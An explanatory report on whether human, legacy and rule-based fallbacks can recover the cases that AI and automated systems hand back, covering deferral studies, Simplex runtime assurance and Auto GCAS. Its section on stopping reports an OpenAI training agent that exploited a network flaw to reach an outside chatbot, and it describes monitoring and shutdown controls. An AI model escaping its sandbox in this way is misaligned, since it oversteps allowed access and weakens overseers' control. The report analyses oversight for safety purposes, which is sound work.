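# Can human or legacy fallbacks recover the situations an AI system hands back?

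## What it takes for a fallback to recover a handback

A handback is the moment when an automated system, such as a factory controller, an autopilot or an AI agent that writes software, passes on a task partway through because it has asked for help, broken down or been stopped. The fallback is whatever the designers expect to take over, often a person but sometimes older equipment or another computer program. Many plans for running AI safely assume that a system of uncertain reliability can do the work as long as something more dependable can take over. Whether that is true depends on how well the fallback can handle the situation it receives, which may be very different from the situations in which people judged it dependable.

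Chemical plants and other process industries met this problem decades ago. Suppose a valve in an automated plant begins to stick. The controller compensates by adjusting other flows, so the readings on the operator's screen stay near normal while the fault grows. When an alarm finally sounds, the controller has little room left to correct, and the operator switches to manual. After months of watching the plant without controlling it, the operator makes too large a first correction. The output overshoots and swings back, and the operator can't tell whether the valve or the correction caused the swing. Each further adjustment adds to the work. If the process can wait several minutes, the operator traces the fault and shuts the unit down. If it can't, the swings carry the pressure past its limit and the vessel ruptures. The example is invented, but *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist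 Bainbridge (1983), identified these difficulties in manual takeover.

The state at handback is everything that affects what can happen next. In the plant, it includes the temperatures, the pressures and the stuck valve. In a software task, it includes half-edited files and messages already sent. Many handbacks leave a task in an intermediate state that the fallback might never have produced or met on its own. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot where its original plan cannot continue.

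A fallback's recoverable set is all the states from which it can reach an acceptable outcome without passing through an unacceptable one. The set depends on the fallback as well as the situation, so an emergency brake that cannot steer has a smaller set than a driver who can brake and steer. Control engineers can calculate the set for some machines. The time budget is the interval between the handback and the point after which nothing can avert harm. Takeover time, measured from the request or failure until the fallback acts, uses up part of that budget, and regaining stable control uses up more.

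Fallbacks differ in what they are good at. A person can reason about a situation nobody foresaw, but needs time to understand it. A rule-based controller acts almost at once, but only by following instructions its designers wrote in advance, such as "brake and stay in the lane". A legacy system is the older equipment, software or manual procedure that did the job before the AI. It may have a long record of good service, but only in situations that its own operation had produced. For example, if a hospital goes back to paper charts halfway through an electronic medication round, the charts will be missing some patients' last doses. Another AI model can read a long log quickly and start at any hour, but if it resembles the model that failed, it may fail at the same point.

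### Four conditions that must hold together

A fallback can recover a handback only if the state lies inside its recoverable set, which contains the states it could recover from at its best, and the time budget is long enough. The fallback must also have the information and skill to act well, working controls, and the authority to use them, and it must not be busy with another handback.

Engineers who write requirements for robots already treat several of these as separate needs. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. Their categories include giving people status and data, allocating control, and preventing hazards and responding to failures. An operator with an excellent display may still lack the authority to restart the machine. *Physical AI* gives an example of missing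 information, in which a gripper closes without securing a cup and the record shows that the grasp failed but not why. The right correction depends on whether the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grip was wrong for the cup, or the motion came too late.

Suppose each of the four conditions holds in 95% of handbacks. If the conditions are independent, all four hold in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of handbacks. This figure is the fallback coverage, the share of handbacks in use that the fallback recovers, weighted by how often they arise. The fallback fails to recover nearly one handback in five, even though each condition fails in only one in twenty.

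The conditions are often not independent, because one bad situation tends to break several of them. A fast-moving fault shortens the time available and also makes the readings harder to interpret. A regional power cut triggers many handbacks at once, so the people who could deal with any one of them are already busy. With four conditions that each hold 95% of the time, coverage can lie anywhere from 80%, if the failures never overlap, to 95%, if they always coincide. Dependence can therefore raise average coverage, but it concentrates the failures. Suppose nine handbacks in ten are easy and each condition holds in 99% of those, while each holds in only 59% of the hard tenth. Every condition still averages 95%, and overall coverage is about 88%, but coverage is 96% in the easy cases and 12% in the hard ones. A trial that included only easy cases would put the fallback's coverage at about 96%.

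Adding a second fallback helps less if the same cause can disable both. Two fallbacks that each fail 5% of the time would both fail in one case in 400 if their failures were independent. If a fifth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, the pair fails in at least one case in 100. Engineers call these shared failures common-cause failures. The robotics survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists software, communication, calibration and power among the dependencies that supposedly redundant parts may share.

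### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explains why a human fallback tends to have poor information and skill at the moment of a handback. In her account, a designer who sees operators as unreliable and inefficient automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have provided little support for them. Operators also have to watch the automation and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

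The routine work that automation removed was also the operator's practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. The judgement of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert may perform like a novice after a long spell of monitoring. Knowledge of the plant also suffers, because people recall most easily what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Losing a skill through lack of practice is called deskilling. Bainbridge distinguished it from a later problem. The automated plants of 1983 relied on former manual operators, but the next generation of operators would never have acquired the skill.

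Even a skilled operator needs time to build an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information. Continuous monitoring is a poor way to keep the picture current, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

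A handback happens because something is wrong, and the process needs unusual actions. The operator should therefore be more skilled and less loaded than average, but automation has taken away their practice, and their clumsy control adds to the workload. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training people.

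Bainbridge's argument rests on what psychologists then knew about memory, attention and manual control, and the paper reports no count of successful or failed takeovers. The argument applies most strongly to systems that rarely hand back control, because, as Bainbridge pointed out, operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. Part of the argument also applies to non-human fallbacks, since a rule-based controller does not forget but still receives the cases that the main system could not manage.

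### Where oversight relies on a fallback

The European Union's AI Act requires a human fallback for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives public benefits. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

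The two articles therefore cover information, skill and authority, but neither sets a time budget. The safe state in Article 14 applies only to the AI system, not to what has happened around it. For example, an official can reverse the refusal of a benefit claim but not the eviction that followed while the claimant waited.

The obligations on high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extended the deadlines and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products.

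AI companies also rely on human intervention in their own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company combines alignment training, isolated computing environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the backstop to these measures, a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room itself goes down.

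### Why stopping is not recovering

Stopping a system keeps it from acting further. Recovering the situation means bringing it to an acceptable outcome. Stopping may be enough to do that, may be only the first step, or may make that outcome harder to reach.

An incident at OpenAI shows how long it can take to stop an agent after a problem is detected. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training, working on a search task, exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI's 35-second stopping time for Control Room is measured from the decision to intervene, so it excludes detection and deliberation. The same limit applies to the AI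 "kill switches" that US lawmakers were seeking that month, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

A deadline with a default action can shorten the deliberation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI had announced such a rule in August, under which the company halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September job ran for five times that long after review began, so the rule either did not yet cover it or did not work as written.

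Halting the agent did not retract the questions it had already sent or close the gap in the network. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while staff investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. OpenAI could take hours to halt the agent and eleven days to make the repair because suspending a training run loses time and money but does not cause a crash.

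Other systems have no safe state to stop in. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with a person. Bainbridge had made the same distinction between processes that can be shut down cheaply, which should shut down automatically, and those such as an aircraft in flight, which someone or something must stabilise. The choice of fallback then depends on how quickly the failure develops. Manual shutdown is feasible if the process can wait several minutes while an operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, heavily practised responses can gain time. Failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response. Where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against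 building the process.

The standard classification of automated driving, defined by the engineering standards body SAE International, depends on who provides the fallback. Its levels run from 0 to 5, and the divisions between Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for handbacks. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and be ready to correct it immediately. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under specified conditions, and the driver may attend to something else but must take over when the car requests it. At Level 4 the car must operate within its specified conditions without a driver's help. If nobody takes over, it must bring itself to a stable stopped state, called a "minimal risk condition" or, in United Nations rules of 2026, a "mitigated risk condition". If it does this in a live traffic lane, it has stopped as designed, but somebody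 still has to move it.

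## Why the cases handed back are harder than average

A car usually prompts its driver to take over when the driving has become difficult for it. Any system that keeps the cases it can handle and passes on the rest behaves similarly, including a robotaxi that calls a remote assistant. The fallback therefore receives a harder mix of cases than the one used to measure its competence. This selection effect occurs even if the fallback's skill has not declined.

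Suppose a person who reads medical scans gets 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones right. Easy cases make up 80% of the total, so the person is right 90% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70). If an AI takes the easy cases and hands back all the hard ones, the person's accuracy drops to 70% because the mix of cases has changed. A manager who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the person's skill had declined.

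If the AI is right on 98% of the cases it keeps, the pair scores 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 92.4%. That is better than the person alone, but a designer who assumed the person would still be right 90% of the time would have predicted 96.4%. The real error rate, 7.6%, is more than twice the predicted 3.6%. A test of the fallback therefore has to use cases that the system hands back.

The result changes if different cases are hard for the AI and for the person. Suppose the AI still hands back 20% of cases and is still right on 98% of the rest, but a case's difficulty for the AI is unrelated to its difficulty for the person. The person then receives the usual mix of cases and gets 90% right, which brings the pair to 96.4%. If the AI hands back only cases that are easy for the person, the person gets 95% right and the pair 97.4%. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning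 model and radiologist* reports such a difference in liver scans, where radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis.

### How a system decides what to hand back

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. The system estimates the probability that its best answer is right and hands the case back if the estimate falls below a fixed level, such as 80%. The rule doesn't depend on who will receive the case or whether they will do any better.

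"Learning to defer" is a family of methods that also estimate how likely the person is to be right on each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises the pair's total errors. The system should hand back case x when

max over y of P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

Here x is what the machine can observe about the case, Y is the correct answer and M is the person's answer. The left side is the probability that the machine's best guess is right. The right side is the probability that the person is right on cases with the same x. If consulting the person carries a penalty, the designer subtracts it from the right side. If the person were equally accurate on every case, the rule would reduce to a fixed threshold on the left side.

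An 80% threshold and the deferral rule can disagree in either direction. If the machine is 75% likely to be right and the person 60%, the threshold hands the case back but the deferral rule keeps it. If the machine is 90% likely to be right and the person 98%, the threshold keeps the case but the deferral rule hands it back. The deferral rule picks whichever of the two is more likely to be right, even when both are likely to be wrong. If the machine has a 40% chance of being right and the person 45%, the rule hands the case back to someone who will probably get it wrong.

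In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so the system has to learn them from past cases that include the person's answers. Mozannar and Sontag gave a neural network one output for each possible answer, plus one for "defer". Training rewards the correct answer on every example, and also rewards "defer" on examples the person got right. In one version, training gives less weight to the correct answer on those examples, so that it focuses on the cases the person tends to get wrong. This can improve the pair's accuracy, but it makes the AI perform worse if the person later becomes unavailable.

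In their test on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the images handed back were slightly harder than average. A simulated annotator, built from real people's labels, was right on 95.2% of all the images. The network kept 52% of them and was right on 99.2% of those, and the pair together were right on 96.3% of all the images. By these figures, the annotator was right on about 93% of the images handed back. A rival method, which trained the classifier without regard to the annotator, handed back only 21% of the images. The annotator was right on about 91% of these, by the same arithmetic, and the pair did no better than the annotator alone.

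A learned rule also depends on the people whose answers trained it. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) note in *No Need for ”Learning” to Defer?* that such rules are sensitive to a change of experts and may need substantial retraining. A single expert's accuracy can also change, a problem *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses.

### Replaying old decisions

Researchers often estimate how a person and an AI would perform together by combining the AI's outputs with decisions people made earlier without AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) uses this method for breast cancer and tuberculosis screening. Its system, CoDoC, takes the confidence score from an existing diagnostic AI. It uses past cases to estimate the range of scores in which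 clinicians do better than the AI, and hands back scans in that range.

In British breast screening, two readers examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. On scans from 25,856 women, using CoDoC to hand selected cases back to this process cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, compared with 96.1% for the usual process, without missing more cancers. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The AI raised more false alarms than a human reader for women over 70, and CoDoC handed back more of their scans, although CoDoC had no information about age. In this study, cases that were hard for the AI were often easier for the reader.

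For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems used to read chest X-rays from Dhaka, but not on the two strongest. For those two, the researchers also fitted CoDoC's rule directly to the test data, which gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the confidence score could achieve. Even then, asking a radiologist improved the results by almost nothing.

Replays capture the difficulty of the selected cases because they use people's real answers to them. But they don't account for how those answers might change if people knew that an AI had handed the case back, or if they saw only such cases. Experiments with people who receive deferred cases show that their answers can change.

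### How people perform on deferred cases

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 paid participants whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 images that an AI model had handed back. Depending on the condition, the researchers told participants that the model had handed the image back, what it had predicted, both or neither.

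Participants who learned neither were right 58.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Individual volunteers who had labelled the project's ordinary images were right about 96% of the time. Selection explains only part of this gap, because the volunteers were different people and the researchers had chosen the 80 images so that the model was wrong on half. But the participants tended to struggle with the same images as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified.

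Accuracy also depended on what participants were told. Those who learned only that the model had deferred were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy on average. When the model was wrong and participants saw its prediction without being told that it had deferred, their accuracy fell to 41.9%.

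Telling people about a deferral can also change which mistakes they make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied 259 clinicians who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. Each clinician treated three cases without AI and then six with it. For one group, the AI hid its predictions about some causes and showed the message "the model defers to you". The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction along with a few right ones.

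On these decisions, clinicians without AI were right 62% of the time and clinicians who saw the deferral message 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the share of needed treatments that clinicians failed to give rose from 31% without AI to 42% with the message, a statistically significant increase. Unnecessary treatment hardly changed. The comparison used the same difficult decisions with and without AI, so a harder mix of cases does not explain the rise.

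One possible explanation is that clinicians took a missing AI prediction as evidence against a cause, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not. The rise was 13 percentage points among those who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice and 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession. The result may differ from the Serengeti one because these clinicians saw some of the AI's predictions alongside the gaps, whereas Bondi and colleagues showed or hid a single answer.

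Deferral can also send the person a disproportionate share of one kind of case. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training data. When the methods handed back about 10% of all images, they handed back 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class.

The researchers then tested how a lopsided queue affects people's accuracy. They asked 226 participants each to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not, without feedback. Participants were right on 72% of smooth galaxies when the two types were equally common, but only 62% when nine images in ten were smooth. The images came from the same pool in both conditions, so the mix itself reduced accuracy. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when most images were non-smooth. Participants seem to have expected a more even mix, since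 after a long run of identical answers they became more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer. They were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and specialists who know what to expect may be less affected. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that their cases may be unevenly distributed.

Not every experiment finds that deferral makes the person's work harder. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases an AI had delegated than on randomly chosen ones.

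### What should come with the case

Handing over a case entirely can waste information that the AI has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the AI and the expert have different information about a case and each is right half the time. Any rule that chooses between their answers is also right half the time, but combining their information gives a better answer.

The AI's input can mislead people too, as the Serengeti experiment showed, so it helps to choose when to provide it. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tests a system that can answer alone, hand the case to a radiologist, or hand it over with the AI's assessment. The test used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the individual findings and the radiologists alone on 91.9%.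 Ordinary deferral, without the third option, also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. The three-way system reached 97.5% and handed back 38% of cases. This was again a replay of recorded readings, on a small dataset, and the researchers had pooled several radiologists' readings into one, so a single radiologist might not do as well.

### Errors that never reach the fallback

A fallback can correct only the cases it receives. In the worked example, the AI is wrong on 2% of the cases it keeps, which is 1.6% of all cases. Even a person who got every handed-back case right could not raise the pair's accuracy above 98.4%. Fallback coverage does not include these errors because the AI never handed those cases back, so a system could raise its coverage by keeping the hardest cases and getting them wrong.

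A model can make more errors on the cases it keeps than on the cases it hands back. In the Serengeti data, the model kept about 149,000 images and was right on 97.8% of them, so it made about 3,300 errors. It handed back 1,297 images, on which it would have made about 550 errors. Roughly six in seven of its errors never reached a person. The model's accuracy was much lower on the images it handed back, so its confidence score did help identify harder images. But it kept so many images that even a small error rate produced most of the errors.

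A designer can reduce these errors by handing back more cases, but this gives the fallback more work. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a system with two thresholds on German screening data. The system cleared scans with very low cancer scores, flagged those with very high scores and referred the rest to a radiologist. The researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers in their validation data scored above it. The system would clear the other 3% without a radiologist's judgement.

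At that setting, the AI correctly cleared 63% of scans at two screening sites not included in its training data. The combination found 89.8% of the cancers, against 87.2% for a single radiologist, and raised fewer false alarms. Raising the retained share to 99% increased the cancers found to 91.0%, but the AI then cleared only 44.5% of scans and false alarms increased. The data contained only cancers that screening had detected, so the simulation left out any that both human readers had missed.

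Better uncertainty estimates can ease this trade-off. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added such estimates to a deferral method for diagnosing fluid around the lungs. The share of patients handed back fell from 69% to 36% with no loss on the study's measure of diagnostic accuracy. No uncertainty estimate will flag every error, so finding the rest requires checking a random sample of the cases the system keeps.

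## Which states a rule-based controller can recover

Only trials can show how well people cope with the cases a system hands back, but engineers can often calculate in advance which states a machine's rule-based controller can recover. They can do this because they know the machine's laws of motion and the controller always responds to the same state in the same way. They can then program the machine to hand over control while recovery is still possible. The calculation is only as accurate as the engineers' description of the machine, and it covers only the dangers they thought to include.

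### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The main controller, which may be a neural network, does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup is a simpler controller that engineers have verified, often by mathematical proof. A monitor decides which of the two operates the machine. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the design, originally to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*.

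Many times a second, the main controller reads the sensors and proposes a command. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce and checks whether the backup could still recover from there. If so, the command goes to the motors; otherwise, the monitor discards it and the backup takes over. Once the machine is well clear of danger, the monitor returns control to the main controller.

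Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, which means checking a system's commands while it operates. Because the check doesn't depend on how the main controller works, engineers can replace or retrain that controller without repeating the safety proof (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). A Simplex monitor blocks any command that would put the machine in a state the backup can't recover from, including mistakes that a confidence threshold would let through because the main controller's confidence was high.

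### When the backup has to take over

The monitor's decision depends on two sets of states. The safe set, S, contains every state in which nothing unacceptable has happened yet. The backup's recoverable set, R, contains the states in S from which the backup can keep the machine inside S from then on. R is usually smaller than S because machines have momentum and their brakes and motors have limited force. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it is in S, but it can no longer stop in time.

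Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before braking starts and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so the backup needs 50 m. At any speed v, the car is in R if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ 0.5v + v²/10

If the backup takes over with 45 m left, the car will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even though it is still in S at that point and nothing has gone wrong yet. A monitor that waited for visible trouble would hand over too late.

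The monitor must therefore switch before the car leaves R, with a margin for what can happen between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) bases this margin on the largest change that can occur in one control period. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the main controller can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could travel 2 m and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. The backup would then need 51.4 m, so the monitor has to switch when about 53.4 m remain.

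Now suppose the main controller reacts without delay and brakes at 8 m/s². It needs only 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. When the obstacle is between 25 and 50 m away, the main controller can still drive safely, but its fallback could not stop in time. If the tyres cannot brake harder than 8 m/s², no controller can stop in less than 25 m. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe.

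A car that always stays inside R has a working fallback but can't use the main controller's full ability. With 45 m of clear road, for instance, it has to slow to about 18.9 m/s. If the car does use the main controller's full ability, it spends some of its time in states where it has no fallback. The more capable the main controller is compared with the backup, the more performance the designer gives up by keeping the car inside R.

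### Calculating the recoverable set

The braking formula is short because the car's state consists of two numbers, distance and speed, and the backup only brakes. Other machines need more general methods.

One method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls for as long as the backup is in control. A machine that starts below a certain level of this quantity therefore stays inside the region that the level encloses.

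Hobbs and colleagues work through a weight on a spring with position p and velocity v, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The backup makes the acceleration equal to −p − v, which pulls the weight towards the centre and slows it down. A suitable Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v²

Under the backup, V changes at the rate −0.2p² − 2v², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The curve V = 1 is an ellipse that lies within the limits, so the backup can recover every state inside it.

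For machines with more variables, engineers write the same kind of expression as xᵀPx, where x is the list of numbers that describe the state and P is a square table of numbers, called a matrix, that sets the region's shape. The condition xᵀPx < 1 describes an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in more dimensions. Checking it takes only a few multiplications, which suits a monitor that must run hundreds of times a second.

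The ellipsoid usually leaves out some recoverable states. In the spring example, a weight at p = 0.95 with v = −0.3 has V = 1.125, which puts it outside the ellipse, yet the backup would bring it to the centre without breaking either limit. Leaving out such states makes the monitor switch too early, which reduces performance. Engineers prefer this error to including states that the backup cannot recover, which would be dangerous.

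Reachability analysis can trace the boundary of R more closely. It calculates every state the machine could reach from a given set of starting states, allowing for unknowns such as how sharply the path will bend. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used it for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They divided the starting states into cells and kept a cell if every route from it stayed within the limit and ended in a small ellipsoid where recovery was already certain. If a cell failed, they split it and tested the pieces.

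Verifying one version of the backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop. While the robot drove, its monitor only looked up the stored cells, so each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average. The calculation gets harder as the number of variables grows. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, start from a small region known to be safe and work backwards to find states that can reach it. In their simulation of a quadcopter with four variables, the larger region found this way let the main controller stay in charge slightly longer. They leave larger systems to future work.

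### Keeping a checked plan ready

Instead of mapping R in advance, a monitor can check each command the main controller proposes by simulating what would happen if the backup took over right after it. The simulation can be short if it ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a landed drone or an aircraft circling in clear airspace.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to unverified backups. The main controller proposes a command, and the backup proposes a complete plan that begins with it. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout and ends in a state that will stay safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command from the plan it stored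 earlier. For a car, the stored plan might be to steer to the roadside and stop, as some automated cars do when the driver does not respond.

The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always available. This safety proof holds even if both controllers are faulty, but it assumes the monitor's model of the machine is correct.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on 15 simulated F-16 fighter jets flying towards one another across a circle 90,000 feet wide. The main controller sent each jet straight to the opposite side. The backup used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which researchers had mostly analysed with only two aircraft. When these networks steered the jets directly, two jets collided. With Black-Box Simplex, no two jets came closer than 1,500.5 feet, just above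 the required 1,500.

The researchers' laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another, the laptop could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. A real-time version for that many aircraft would probably need faster or parallel computation. If a check ran out of time, the aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plan, but they would make less progress towards their destinations.

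### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two physical Simplex systems with neural networks as the main controllers. The first balanced a rod upright on the end of a rotating arm, a task in which the state changes within milliseconds. The state, x, consisted of two angles and their rates of change. The researchers calculated an ellipsoid for a conventional backup controller and used xᵀPx as an index of instability, which is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only after it fell below 0.1.

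When someone pushed the rod hard, the network began to lose control. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed. Calculating the index took less than half a millionth of a second. The network's slowest reply took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period, so the monitor also checked whether replies were arriving on time and could trigger a handback if they stopped.

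This monitor checked the rod's current state, not the state the next command would produce, so one bad command could have carried the rod out of R before the monitor reacted. Nesti and colleagues accepted this risk because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. The rod never left R this way in their experiments. They also simulated recoveries from points on the ellipsoid's edge, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and the backup succeeded every time. As they note, such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

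The second system was a small rover that drove along a 20 m corridor. The researchers defined three zones for it by distance to the nearest wall or obstacle, as measured by a laser scanner, instead of calculating an ellipsoid. The outer zone limited the rover to 1.5 m/s, the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and the inner zone made it stop. The wheels slipped on the corridor floor, so the researchers set these limits by experiment. They checked the front zones by driving the rover toward a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time.

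In normal driving, the network never commanded more than 1 m/s, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the backup ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When the researchers simulated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands, the rover weaved between the walls, but the zones slowed it down and it still reached the end. The monitor and backup ran in a protected part of the computer, so an attack on the network's software would not also disable them.

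Nesti and colleagues present these results as demonstrations and do not give a success rate over many trials. The zones at the sides of the rover were smaller than the ones in front, because larger side zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only 2 m wide. The backup could prevent a collision but could not complete the journey. After a safety stop, it handed the situation to a person, who had to confirm that it was safe before the network could drive again.

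### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on F-16 jets in autumn 2014. The pilot is the main controller and the computer is the fallback. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over. Its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity.

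Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. The instructor had the information and skill to save the aircraft but no way to control it. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

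In the rescue, the system recovered a state that no person could have, because the only person with access to the controls was unconscious. The rescue is little evidence of how often the system succeeds. Estimating that would require counting the dives it should have stopped, including any that ended in a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98% but don't define the measure.

Much of the design work on Auto GCAS went into stopping it from acting when it shouldn't. The developers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Auto GCAS must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its nose points too far above its direction of travel. It must also stay inactive if a component it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre, choose a smaller safety buffer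 for low flying, or turn the system off.

The developers also had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers concluded that an alert pilot would act more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment for recovery. If Auto GCAS waits until 1.5 seconds remain, it should not interrupt a pilot who is flying normally. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft lost more than 900 feet a second on average, or more than 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds.

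Acting earlier would leave a larger margin for error, but it could reduce pilots' protection if they turned the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

### The cost of switching early

Cautious switching wastes some of the main controller's ability even when that controller is working perfectly. In a four-aircraft test by Mehmood and colleagues, the original collision-avoidance networks kept the jets at least 5,342 feet apart, although they needed only 1,500 feet. Black-Box Simplex let the jets pass within 1,600 feet of each other, so they stayed closer to their direct routes.

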